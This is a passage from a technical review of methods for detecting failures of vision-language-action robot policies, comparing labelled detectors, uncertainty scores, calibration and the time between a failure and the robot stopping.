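The score is the running sum of the network's outputs. If the network outputs 0.1 for ten steps and 0.8 for the next five, the score is 1 after ten steps and 5 after fifteen. Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed rollout and down at every step of a successful one. A second version uses an LSTM and outputs a score between 0 and 1 without summing. The threshold for both versions is a conformal band calibrated on successful rollouts of the training tasks.

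Each test on LIBERO-10 held out three of the ten tasks. The other seven, with 50 rollouts each, provided 210 labelled rollouts for training and 140 for tuning and calibration. The evaluation also used SimplerEnv, which simulates real robot set-ups, and a real Franka arm that performed 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures of each. In LIBERO, all rollouts of a task were cut to the same length so that a detector couldn't score well just by tracking elapsed time. The table gives the AUROC on tasks the detector was not trained on.

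| Policy and test | SAFE, small network | SAFE, LSTM | Distance to stored features | Best score without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.654 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.804 | 0.845 | 0.846 | 0.853 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.752 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.848 | 0.801 | 0.713 | 0.737 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.642 | 0.587 | 0.595 | 0.535 |

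The last column covers scores such as the variance of sampled actions, STAC, and the entropy of the VLA's tokens. It shows only the best score in each row, which overstates how well any single score performs. Uncertainty scores slightly outperformed SAFE in two of the four simulated tests, but the differences are smaller than the variation between choices of held-out tasks. Token entropy and token probability, which take the least computation, were mostly close to chance on OpenVLA.

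The method in the fourth column measures whether the current features are closer to those from failed training rollouts or to those from successful ones, so it uses the same labels as SAFE. It averaged 0.739 over the four simulated tests, compared with 0.780 for SAFE's small network, and no label-free score that ran on all four exceeded 0.71. Much of SAFE's advantage over uncertainty scores therefore seems to come from labels and internal features rather than the particular network.

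On the real robot, the score of SAFE's small network fell from 0.868 on familiar tasks to 0.642 on new ones. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more diverse, so their failures had less in common. Successes and failures overlapped in the plot of features from the real robot.

The conformal guarantee doesn't extend to new tasks, because the calibration rollouts come from other tasks. The false alarm rate there stayed close to the chosen α in two of the five tests and exceeded it in the other three.

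### One label for a whole rollout

SAFE's training treats every step of a failed rollout as a failure. If a robot grasps a carrot but then drops it beside the bowl, the grasp is treated as a failure even if it looks exactly like the grasps in successful rollouts. The running total makes this worse because it includes the first step's output in every later total. In a 50-step rollout, the printed loss counts the first step's output 50 times and the last step's output once. The earliest steps therefore get the most weight, although they are when the robot is least likely to have made a mistake.

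This may explain why SAFE flagged 40% of the failures on LIBERO-10 with π0-FAST after the first step, before a person could have seen anything wrong. The detector was probably responding to signs that a task or starting position was difficult, as may have happened with TAIL-Safe.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also uses a single label per rollout, but requires only that the highest score in a failed rollout exceed the highest score in a successful one by a margin, so an ordinary grasp need not score high. A second loss term treats the sharpest rise in the failed rollout's score as the onset of failure and pushes the average score after it above the average before it.

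Labelling every step as a failure instead lowered balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points, with the rest of the method unchanged. The method's gain over SAFE was smaller. On new LIBERO-10 tasks, its balanced accuracy was 0.834 for OpenVLA and 0.892 for π0, compared with 0.775 and 0.801 for SAFE's small network. Four scores based on repeated sampling achieved between 0.49 and 0.73. On a real arm controlled by π0.5, a later VLA, the method scored 0.914 and 0.972 on new tasks from two sets, compared with 0.797 and 0.878 for SAFE.

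### Buying a few onset labels

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) asked people to label only a few rollouts with the time each went wrong. Their detector uses the same kind of internal features as SAFE and learns in two stages.

1. **Rough labels from the actions.** A formula adds up how much successive action chunks disagree and how large the movements are, and rescales the sum to between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict this number from the features, with no human labels.
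2. **Exact labels for the hardest rollouts.** The computer picks the rollouts on which the network is least certain, meaning that its outputs are closest to 0.5 on average. A person goes through these frame by frame and marks the failure onset. If the robot recovers and succeeds, the person also marks the recovery, so a successful rollout can contain failure steps.

The training tasks supplied 150 rollouts. The budget was 15% of these, or about 22, although another passage gives it as 15% of the 90 rollouts used for training, or about 14. The test used the seven other LIBERO-10 tasks. The table compares the small-network versions of both detectors by AUROC, first for distinguishing failure steps from normal steps and then failed rollouts from successful ones.

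| Policy | Steps: SAFE | Steps: FailureSpot | Rollouts: SAFE | Rollouts: FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.677 | 0.818 |
| π0-FAST | 0.819 | 0.858 | 0.695 | 0.826 |
| OpenVLA | 0.647 | 0.630 | 0.545 | 0.503 |

The gains are large for π0 and absent for OpenVLA. Ma and colleagues point out that OpenVLA has no overlapping chunks to compare. OpenVLA also typically fails by stopping, whereas the formula, as printed, gives higher failure scores to larger movements, and a single weighted sum can't flag both stopping and excessive movement as failures.

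For π0, training on the rough labels alone gave a step-level AUROC of 0.307, which is worse than chance. Adding exact labels raised it to 0.783 when the rollouts to label were chosen at random, and to 0.905 when the most uncertain ones were chosen. The same number of exact labels without the rough labels gave 0.618. It is surprising that such misleading rough labels helped, and the effect may not carry over to other settings, since the experiment used three random seeds and seven test tasks.

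### Adding contrasting cases

Better timing doesn't help if the scene changes in a way the training rollouts never covered. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) kept SAFE's single label per rollout but changed the data. They took an ordinary scene, added an irrelevant object or reworded the instruction, ran the VLA again and labelled the new outcome. They added these contrast rollouts to both the training and calibration sets. For example, they changed "Pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" to "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl" and put a soft toy on the table.

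On a real Franka arm, each of two policies had about 85 ordinary rollouts and just over 60 contrast rollouts. The test rollouts had larger changes, including new objects, clutter and different lighting. The table gives F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught, averaged over error levels α from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Policy and test | SAFE | Contrast in training | Contrast in calibration | Contrast in both | Alarm in every rollout |
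|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real robot | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Contrast rollouts helped in every test, but the last column shows that on the real robot with π0, an alarm that always sounded would have had a higher F1 than any version of the detector. F1 does not count successful rollouts in which the detector correctly stays silent, and a score of 0.73 for constant alarms implies that about 58% of these rollouts failed. Averaging over α also obscures the results at the settings an engineer would want. At α = 0.1, F1 for π0 was 0.17 with SAFE and 0.30 with contrast rollouts in both sets.

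The paper also reports a "ROC-AUC" that rose from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST on the real robot. These values aren't comparable with an ordinary AUROC, because the area covers only the thresholds tested and a detector that always raises an alarm scores 0 instead of 0.5.

When Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled further changes, such as lighting and table texture, the detector generally did worse than it did with only added objects and reworded instructions. As with FAIL-Detect's separate bands, the engineer has to know in advance which changes to expect.

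### Recognising a failure or predicting one

FailureSpot marks the steps before a failure's onset as normal and those after it as failures, which trains a detector to recognise that something has gone wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead marks every step up to the onset as a failure and leaves out everything after it, to train its detector to recognise what precedes a failure. The detector gave more early warnings on LIBERO-X, a larger set of simulated tasks, with this labelling than with three alternatives, including SAFE's.

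Imagine a robot that reaches for a cup, passes too close to a hot pan on the way, and drops the cup after four seconds. The different labels would be:

| Label | 0–2 s: reaching | 2–3 s: too close to the pan | 3–4 s: lifting the cup | After 4 s: cup dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (SAFE) | failure | failure | failure | failure |
| Onset (FailureSpot) | normal | normal | normal | failure |
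| Before onset (Podolinsky and colleagues) | failure | failure | failure | left out |
| Safety | safe | unsafe | safe | safe, if nothing breaks |

If the robot had held on to the cup, the first three rows would show "normal" throughout, and the safety row would still show "unsafe" at the pan.

Like SAFE, the early-warning detector learns to classify ordinary reaching as failure, and it may partly detect difficult tasks rather than failures. Its test was strict, however, because an alarm counted only if it came at or before the onset of failure. The score was the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Raising the alarm at the first step of randomly chosen rollouts would score 0.20. On tasks requiring a skill absent from training, such as pushing a button, the detector scored 0.39 and SAFE's LSTM version 0.30. On new tasks with familiar skills, both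 scored 0.40. On a real robot, the detector scored 0.26 and SAFE 0.25, barely better than random alarms.

FailureSpot scored only 0.20 to 0.26 on new LIBERO-X tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues had to rebuild it from the paper, and their version had onset labels for far fewer rollouts. The test also did not count detections made just after a failure began, which FailureSpot's labels train it to make. The score may also be low because in 37% of the LIBERO-X failures the robot went for the wrong object, which it can do with steady movements.

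A language model labelled the onset times from the videos, at about one cent per failed rollout. If such labels are accurate enough, rationing human labels, as FailureSpot does, becomes less important. Onset labels also make it possible to calibrate for both false alarms and missed or late alarms. For each candidate threshold, Podolinsky and colleagues counted the calibration successes with an alarm and the failures without a timely one. They accepted the threshold only if a statistical test showed, with 90% confidence overall, that both true rates met their targets. The method returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 trials, even though the permitted false alarm rates were generous, from 15% to 50%.

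In the trials that passed, both targets held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false alarm target held in 40–86% of these trials and the early-warning target in 57–90%. A threshold set from successes alone met its false alarm target on new tasks in at most 21% of trials, but that figure includes the difficult trials in which the stricter method gave no threshold.

### A perfect failure alarm and the harm it misses

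Unlike ILeSiA, none of these detectors learned from frame-by-frame safety labels. To measure how far outcome and safety differ, *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added hazards such as hot cookware, fragile objects and narrow gaps to simulated tasks and sorted each policy's rollouts into four groups.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
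| OpenVLA-oft (a later version of OpenVLA) | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| ACT (a smaller imitation-learning policy) | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

A detector that perfectly predicted task success or failure would raise 52 alarms in 100 OpenVLA-oft rollouts, 37 of them for failures that broke no safety rule. It would also miss 6 of the 21 unsafe rollouts, because the robot completed the task in those. For ACT, it would miss 12 of 49 unsafe rollouts. The share missed can be much larger when tasks are built around a hazard, as in *SafeStage*, where most successes were unsafe.

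Safety violations in successful rollouts also differ in how long they last. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) shows a successful LIBERO-10 rollout in which the contact force exceeded its limit for less than one control step, and another in which the robot moved a bystander object, which stayed displaced. In a pot-lifting rollout examined by Lyu and colleagues, the robot succeeded after spending 62% of the time too close to a hazard or past a safety limit. Outcome labels would mark all of these steps as normal, so a detector trained on those labels would learn to associate such movements with success.

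Safety labels are easy to get in simulation, because the simulator can compute the distance to a hot pan or the force on a glass at every step. On a real robot, the labels would have to come from a person or extra sensors. The VLA's features would also have to encode the hazard, which feature collapse could prevent.

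## Estimating what a large pretrained policy does not know, 2026

SAFE and its successors need labeled failed rollouts, which a user who types a new instruction doesn't have. Four studies from 2026 propose scores that don't have to be learned from failures. Three estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the training data. The fourth approximates the spread of sampled actions with less computation.

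### Size and variety

Researchers could train several copies of a small 2018 policy and measure how much the copies disagreed. A typical VLA, however, has between half a billion and several billion parameters, and pretraining it five times to build a monitor would cost far too much. Dropout is not an easy substitute, because it suits networks that were trained with it, and many VLAs were not.

The cheap alternative is to sample several chunks from one policy and measure their spread. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a standard formula to show what this leaves out. If the weights θ are themselves uncertain, the variance of an action a, given an observation x, has two parts:

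Var(a) = E[Var(a | x, θ)] + Var(E[a | x, θ]).

The left part is the average spread of actions within one version of the policy (aleatoric), and the right part is the spread between the average actions of different versions (epistemic). If there are two versions and each moves the gripper left (−1) half the time and right (+1) half the time, the aleatoric part is 1 and the epistemic part is 0. If one version always moves left and the other always moves right, the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is 1. An engineer who samples from only one version therefore sees a large spread in the first case, which is harmless, and none in the second, where the training data doesn't determine which way to go.

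### Comparing two copies step by step

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, get a second version by fine-tuning the same pretrained policy twice, with the data in a different order. (Römer also led the work on FIPER.) Their score applies to policies that use flow matching. Velocity-field disagreement, or VFD, measures how much the directions that the two copies predict differ at the same points on the way from noise (s = 0) to a finished chunk (s = 1):

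VFD = the average over all steps of [s / (1 − s)] · ‖v₁(x, s) − v₂(x, s)‖².

Here x is the partly generated chunk from the copy that controls the robot, and v₁ and v₂ are the two predicted directions. The weight s/(1 − s) comes from a proof that, for exact flow models, the integral of this quantity equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The weight is 0 for pure noise, 1 halfway and 9 at s = 0.9. With ten steps, directions that differ by 0.1 at every step give a score of 0.02. Directions that differ by 1 give 1.9, and nearly half of that comes from the last step. If both copies have learned to go left or right equally often, their directions agree everywhere and the score is 0.

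The simulated test used 1,800 rollouts of ten long household tasks, with changes to the camera position, lighting, background, object layout, sensor noise or the robot's starting pose. The real test used 152 rollouts of three tasks, with new objects in the background, such as fruit or a pan. The thresholds came from 20 successful rollouts per task in simulation and ten on the real robot, all without these changes. Each cell gives the balanced accuracy, then the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left unflagged.

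| Test | VFD | Action-chunk entropy | logpZO | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, camera moved | 0.72 (90% / 54%) | 0.73 (73% / 74%) | 0.65 (99% / 32%) | 0.61 (100% / 22%) |
| Simulation, all six changes | 0.79 (92% / 66%) | 0.75 (75% / 75%) | 0.68 (99% / 37%) | 0.67 (99% / 35%) |
| Real robot | 0.73 (60% / 87%) | 0.54 (22% / 85%) | 0.70 (90% / 49%) | 0.69 (98% / 40%) |

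After the camera moved, the two novelty detectors (logpZO and random network distillation) flagged 68% and 78% of the successful rollouts. VFD flagged 46%, and action-chunk entropy matched its balanced accuracy. VFD also caught only 30% of failures on a real-robot drawer task and 38% on Push-T, where nothing in the scene was unfamiliar. For a robot that fails in 5 of 100 runs, the average simulated rates would give about 5 true alarms and 32 false ones, and the real-robot rates would give about 3 true and 12 false.

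Some direct evidence suggests that VFD measures missing data and not just difficulty. Römer and colleagues used it to choose which demonstrations to collect next. After 150 new demonstrations on the real robot, the average success rate was 47%, compared with 39% when they chose at random. Demonstrations of tasks that are hard for reasons other than missing data should have helped less.

The policy took 170 milliseconds to generate a chunk on a consumer graphics card, and VFD added 89 milliseconds. Most of the fixed part of this added time came from the second copy processing the images and the instruction separately. With four copies, balanced accuracy on the real robot rose to 0.78, but the added time increased to 251 milliseconds. A stripped-down version that compared one chunk at one step added 32 milliseconds and scored 0.70.

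### Shaking the weights

A second copy also takes a training run and the memory to store it. The perturbation study avoids the training run by adding random numbers to the weights of the existing policy:

W′ = W + (σ / √d) · A Bᵀ.

W is one of the policy's weight matrices, d is the number of its inputs, and σ sets the strength of the disturbance. A and B are matrices of random numbers with only 64 columns, so drawing and storing them takes little compute and memory. The monitor keeps the same disturbance for a whole rollout. It runs the original policy and four disturbed versions on each observation, all starting from the same noise, and takes the variance of their actions, averaged over the chunk and over the last five predictions. The idea is that if the training data firmly determined the right action, a small change to the weights should hardly alter it.

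Starting every version of the policy from the same noise removes most of the variation that comes from having several correct actions, though perhaps not all of it. When going left and going right are both correct, a noise sample near the boundary between them could produce a left movement in one version and a right movement in another.

The study tested π0.5 on 6,000 simulated rollouts in 12 sets, with changed object positions, scenes or object appearances. The perturbation score had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for the variance of sampled chunks, and did better than sampling in all 12 sets. Entropy averaged 0.843, but it did better than the perturbation score in six sets, including all three with long tasks.

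In a test on a real arm, the policy had to put a black cup in a box after learning the task with a green one. Over 30 successes and 20 failures, the perturbation score reached an AUROC of 0.862, and random network distillation reached 0.948. The study suggests that an unfamiliar image is a good sign of failure in such a constrained task. It was a poor sign with the moved cameras, where most successes also looked unfamiliar.

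The method's sensitivity to σ is a weakness. The best value was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on the real robot, where 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.40, worse than guessing. An engineer who carried over the simulated setting could end up with an alarm that fires more often on successful rollouts than on failed ones. The real-robot value was chosen using 20 successes and 10 failures, so the method did need labelled failures, even though it needs no training.

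The study gives no timings. The disturbed weights are in the part of π0.5 that processes images and language, so each version repeats most of the policy's computation. Using one disturbed version instead of four would avoid much of this computation, and the average AUROC would fall only to 0.852.

### The bend in the path from noise to action

Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, use no copies and no extra samples. Their score, accel, comes from numbers that the policy computes anyway. If only one action a* is right, an exact flow model points straight at it from everywhere, and the path from noise to action is a straight line at constant speed. If several actions are possible, the path starts towards their average and turns later. The score adds up the changes in direction and speed:

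accel = p · (‖v₁ − v₀‖ + … + ‖vₚ₋₁ − vₚ₋₂‖) / (‖v₀‖ + … + ‖vₚ₋₁‖),

where v₀, v₁ and so on are the predicted velocities at successive steps and p is the number of steps counted.

For example, a policy might generate a sideways movement in four steps, starting from noise at 0.3. If every demonstration moved to +1, the velocity is 0.7 at each step and accel is 0. If half the demonstrations moved to −1 and half to +1, an exact model gives velocities of −0.30, −0.17, 0.34 and 2.92. The path drifts towards the average of the demonstrations, then turns and ends near +1, and accel is about 3.5.

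The policy in this example has fully learned both movements, but its accel score is still high, whereas VFD would be 0. Rao and colleagues write in their appendix that the spread their theory ties to accel is aleatoric, and that the bent paths they saw in unfamiliar scenes are an empirical observation the theory doesn't cover. In their tests, accel rose and fell with the spread of repeated samples, with rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.83 when they used the whole path. Accel is best seen as a replacement for sampling that takes almost no extra computation but also tends to react to harmless variety, as sampling does.

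To turn accel into an alarm, Rao and colleagues keep a running sum S of how far it exceeds its normal level μ plus an allowance k:

S(now) = max(0, S(before) + accel − μ − k).

Suppose μ + k is 0.07 and the threshold for S is 0.10. A single reading of 0.10 adds only 0.03 to S, which falls back to zero when accel returns to normal, but four such readings in a row set off the alarm. The threshold comes from the highest value of S in each successful calibration rollout. The method uses this fixed threshold rather than a band that changes with time because failed rollouts run until the time limit. In the simulated tests, 26–55% of failures lasted longer than any calibration success, so there were no real calibration data for setting a band at those late steps.

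They compared the detectors in eight simulated settings and on a real two-armed robot that sorted medical supplies. The table gives the share of failures caught in five of the nine settings, with thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10%. The remaining settings used GR00T-style and other VLAs. RoboCasa is a set of simulated kitchen tasks.

| Policy and test | accel | Action-chunk entropy | SAFE |
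|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 49% | 30% | 83% |
| SmolVLA, RoboCasa | 77% | 25% | 75% |
| VLA-JEPA, RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 59% |
| π0.5, real robot | 94% | 79% | 38% |
| Average of all nine settings | 69% | 58% | 64% |

This is a good result for a score that needs almost no resources. However, the comparison puts SAFE at a disadvantage, because it had only 32 labelled rollouts for training in simulation and six on the real robot. The real-robot thresholds came from eight successes. The lowest average false alarm rate that eight successes can guarantee is 11%, so the 10% rate there is a target, not a guarantee.

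The alarms came 17 to 34 predictions before the failed rollouts ended, but those rollouts usually ended at the time limit. In a published example, a pitcher slipped from the gripper, accel then rose sharply, and the alarm followed several predictions later. That alarm was early enough to save time but too late to prevent the slip.

On the two-armed robot, Rao and colleagues also computed accel for each arm separately. When someone covered the left wrist camera, the left arm's alarm sounded 1.2 seconds later, and the right arm's sounded about 15 seconds after that. An operator could use the delay between the alarms to decide where to look first.

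### Carrying the uncertainty of the weights through to the action

In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single policy and its training data. They start with a Laplace approximation of the network's last layer and keep the other layers fixed. A weight gets a large variance if the data hardly constrain it, meaning that it could change a good deal without making the policy fit its demonstrations any worse. The hard part is working out how uncertainty about these weights affects an action chunk that the policy builds up over many steps.

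An earlier method, BayesDiff, treats the policy as if it drew new weights at every step, so the errors partly cancel. Suppose an error in the weights shifts the velocity by δ, which has a variance of 1, and the policy takes T steps of length 1/T. With an independent error at each step, the final variance is T · (1/T)² = 1/T, or 0.1 for ten steps and 0.01 for a hundred. But a real policy uses the same weights throughout, so the shifts add up to δ and the variance is 1 for any number of steps. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues proved that BayesDiff's total variance shrinks towards zero in this way as the steps get finer.

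Their method, CoMP, keeps track of how the half-finished chunk depends on the weight error. It updates two tables of covariances at each step:

C(next) = A C + B Σ

P(next) = A P Aᵀ + A C Bᵀ + B Cᵀ Aᵀ + B Σ Bᵀ.

Σ is the covariance of the weights, P is the covariance of the chunk, and C is the covariance between the weights and the chunk. A and B describe how changes in the current chunk and in the weights, respectively, carry over to the next step. BayesDiff in effect sets C to zero. The uncertainty score is the sum of the variances in the final P. The better of two versions estimates A by sending 2D + 1 nearby chunks through the network, where D is the number of values in a chunk. For π0.5 with ten actions of seven numbers each, D is 70, so the estimate needs 141 chunks.

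On three simulated tasks, BayesDiff recovered 6–23% of the variance found by drawing thousands of sets of weights, and CoMP came within 0.2% of that variance. The close match confirms CoMP's calculation, but CoMP and the sampling use the same last-layer approximation, so the comparison can't show whether that approximation captures what the policy does not know.

Estimates based on the last layer alone seem to miss too much of a policy's uncertainty. Römer and colleagues found that VFD tracked success rates much better with a second fine-tuned copy than with weights drawn from a last-layer approximation. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues gave π0.5 specific, ordinary and vague instructions for ten simulated tasks, keeping the images unchanged, and the uncertainty computed from the last layer alone was nearly the same for all three. They attribute such insensitivity to feature collapse. To address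 it, they added the policy's internal codes for the image, the instruction and the robot's state as inputs to the uncertainty calculation, leaving the actions unchanged. CoMP and all but one of the other uncertainty scores they tried then rose as the instructions became vaguer.

The failure-detection experiments used π0.5 on nine LIBERO-90 tasks that it had not been trained on and where it succeeded 30–70% of the time. CoMP reached an accuracy of 0.794, the highest among the scores that need no second trained policy. On three easier simulated tasks, it only matched the best of these scores, and pairs of separately trained policies did better.

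CoMP took 1.85 seconds per decision for π0.5 on a data-centre GPU, and 3.38 seconds for SmolVLA, which predicts longer chunks. A peg moving at five centimetres a second would travel about nine centimetres before the π0.5 score was ready. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues suggest accepting the delay when a missed failure is worse than a slow decision. This works only if the robot can safely stand still while it waits.

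CoMP's 0.794 and VFD's 0.79 in simulation are hardly comparable, because CoMP was tested with π0.5 on new tasks and VFD with SmolVLA on known tasks with altered scenes. Even the same uncertainty score can perform differently between studies. Action-chunk entropy had a balanced accuracy of 0.54 in the real-robot study with fruit in the background and 0.725 in the one with the black cup.

### The wrong burner

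Among the failures that accel missed, Rao and colleagues found a rollout in which the robot should have turned off one stove burner but turned on a different one. Accel stayed low throughout. Rao and colleagues trace the error to the part of the model that interprets the instruction, where there is nothing for accel to measure.

In a flow-matching VLA, a large vision-language network turns the images and the instruction into an internal code c. A smaller network, the action generator, then uses c to turn random noise into an action chunk. The generator receives the instruction only through c. Accel, the entropy of sampled chunks and the variance of sampled chunks depend only on how the generator behaves for a given c.

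Suppose the instruction is "turn off the right burner", but the vision-language network produces the code that normally goes with "turn on the left burner". The generator has seen many demonstrations of turning on the left burner, so its path is straight and its samples agree. Any score computed from the generator must be the same as if the instruction had been to turn on the left burner, because the generator receives the same code in both cases. Sampling a thousand chunks instead of ten wouldn't help, because they would all be generated from the same wrong code.

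The argument is weaker if the code reflects some uncertainty about the instruction. An ambiguous instruction may produce a code between two familiar ones, and the generator's samples may then divide between the burners. A monitor can detect that disagreement, but it cannot detect a mistake when the samples agree on the wrong burner.

Changing the vision-language network is more promising. Römer and colleagues tested a version of VFD that replaces the second copy with a randomly disturbed one. When they disturbed only the action generator, balanced accuracy on the real robot was at most 0.62. Disturbing both networks raised it to 0.68 but increased total computing time from 1.08 to 1.17 times that of the policy alone. Some of the useful disagreement therefore seems to arise before the action generator runs.

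Even so, this works only if the copies disagree about the instruction, and they may not. Two copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained policy inherit the same understanding of language, and a small perturbation may not change a firmly learned misreading. The five policies that Ahmed and Begum trained to pick up candy often chose the same wrong action. The 2026 tests provide little evidence of how often this happens with instructions. Römer and colleagues left reworded instructions out of their failure-detection test because the policy succeeded only 6% of the time with them, and the perturbation study changed positions, scenes and objects but not the wording.

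Detecting the wrong burner requires information that doesn't depend on how the policy interprets the instruction. A sensor on the stove would provide this, as would a separate model that compares the video with the original request, like Sentinel's second detector.

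## What the robot can do after an alarm, and how quickly, 2025–2026

An alarm has no effect until something stops the robot or moves it somewhere safe. The arm keeps moving during every step between the camera and the motors. The right response depends on the hazard, because stopping sometimes causes the harm.

### From camera frame to standstill

Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 metres a second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, and its camera takes 20 images a second. A peg slips just after the camera takes an image, so the slip first appears in the next image. The computer then calculates the score. If the robot finishes its current action chunk before responding, up to half a second more can pass before it brakes.

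| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next image | up to 0.05 s | 2.5 cm |
| Scoring with ILeSiA | 0.035 s | 1.8 cm |
| Scoring with logpZO | 0.033–0.04 s | 1.7–2 cm |
| Scoring with STAC | 1.45 s | 72.5 cm |
| Finishing the current chunk | up to 0.5 s | 25 cm |
| Braking | 0.2 s | 5 cm |

The scoring times were measured, and the other figures are calculated from the assumed speeds and intervals. Vanc and colleagues found that ILeSiA's scoring time varied by about 15 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues timed the novelty score logpZO and the consistency score STAC on the same graphics card.

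With logpZO, the arm travels up to 34.5 centimetres after the slip before stopping, or 9.5 centimetres if it can brake mid-chunk. With STAC, the distances are 105 and 80 centimetres. Sampling fewer than 256 chunks would make STAC faster, but Xu and colleagues note that it would make the score less reliable.

Braking in the middle of a chunk requires a direct connection from the monitor to the motor controller. Even then, a score based on sampled chunks can't be updated until the policy predicts again. Xu and colleagues also compute logpZO only when the policy predicts, although a score that uses only observations could run on every image. Rules against false alarms add more delay. If an alarm requires three high scores in a row at 20 images a second, the arm travels another five centimetres before the alarm is raised.

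### How long a failure takes to show

A score may also rise only long after something has gone wrong. Huang and colleagues measured this delay for their surgical robot. Their score measures how badly the latest image fits the previous images and the robot's commanded movements, over a window of eight images. Three annotators marked when each failure began, except for failures induced in simulation, which kept their original labels. They counted a failure as detected only if the score exceeded its threshold at or after the failure's onset.

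By this rule, the wrist camera caught 306 of 320 failures and gave false alarms in 2 of 80 successful rollouts. A fixed camera caught only 46% of the failures, probably because it had a poorer view of the instrument tip. Huang and colleagues then replayed the recordings with their original timing and included the computing time in the delay. The mean of 0.98 seconds conceals a wide range:

- Simulated blood on the camera set off the alarm after 0.07 seconds.
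- A dropped needle took 0.44 seconds.
- An insecure grip on the needle took 1.77 seconds.
- An unfamiliar starting position took 3.44 seconds.

Because the simulator ran at about a fifth of real speed and the annotators used wall-clock time, a one-second delay in those tests seems to correspond to only about 0.2 seconds of robot motion. The average delay for the 76 failures caught on the two physical tasks works out to about 0.9 seconds. The arm in the example would travel 45 centimetres in that time, which is further than it would travel during all the other stages combined when using logpZO. Surgical instruments usually move much more slowly.

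These averages leave out the 14 failures that the monitor missed. Under Huang and colleagues' rule, a monitor that warned before onset and then went quiet would count as having missed the failure, whereas Podolinsky and colleagues counted only alarms at or before onset. Huang and colleagues' rule prevents a lucky early alarm from counting as a detection, but it also excludes a warning that might have prevented the failure.

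*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* examines alarms raised before and after the onset of failure. Its monitor splits a VLA's internal activity into features and labels those that match a specific fact, such as the gripper being about to close. In simulation with π0.5, the monitor caught 99% of failures, with a median delay of 10 steps. To check that it did more than measure elapsed time, the study also tested a timer that raised an alarm once an attempt had lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. The timer's alarms came 49 to 158 steps after onset, compared with 10 to 28 for the monitor.

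With OpenVLA, 7–21% of the monitor's alarms came before failure onset. For a monitor that used all of the policy's internal activity, the share was 29–38% on two of the three task sets. The study attributes early alarms to irrelevant differences between rollouts. That may often be right, but some could be correct warnings. The study places onset at the last time the robot drops the object or at the step by which a fixed share of successful attempts had reached a stage that the failed attempt never reaches, whichever is earlier. If the gripper closes too soon and misses the bowl, onset may come only when the grasp is overdue, so an alarm at the moment of the mistake would count as early.

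On a physical robot, the best monitor chosen in advance caught 8 of 11 failures in a stove task, with one false alarm. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The operator typically stopped it about two seconds after the failure began, so the alarms probably came at about the time the failures began. Stopping the arm at the alarm could avoid two seconds of pointless or harmful movement, but alarms this late leave little time to prevent the failure.

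### The point of no return

People mark a failure when they can see it, which may be after it has become unavoidable. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that yanks an open bag of Skittles up by its closed end. The sweets will spill even if the arm then slows down or turns the bag. In one of the paper's simulations, a robot knocked over two blocks. The blocks lay flat at step 28, but by the system's estimate their fall was already unavoidable at step 14. An alarm at step 20 would have come before the visible failure but too late to prevent it.

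The robot can prevent a failure only if the alarm comes before the failure is unavoidable and the robot's response still works at that moment. A pause may be enough during a slow insertion, but if a bag is already swinging, the robot may need to make a particular movement.

### Pausing, yielding and backing up

ILeSiA pauses the robot and prompts the supervisor to confirm or reject the fault. The robot continues once the supervisor answers. If the robot can wait safely, a slow answer only delays the task. This is less demanding than relying on a person to notice danger while the robot moves, as in the *Mirror Eyes* experiment.

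A robot can also yield gradually. Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²*, use a controller that pulls the arm towards its target like a spring. The spring's stiffness depends on the policy's uncertainty σ:

K = K₀^((1 − σ)/(1 − σₜₕ)).

Suppose K₀ is 600 newtons per metre and the limit σₜₕ is 0.5. At the limit, an arm held five centimetres from its target pushes with 30 newtons. When σ reaches 0.75, the stiffness falls to about 24 newtons per metre and the force to 1.2 newtons. An arm this soft may let a heavy object sink. Under the printed formula, most of the drop in stiffness happens beyond the limit, although the text describes the arm softening as it approaches the limit.

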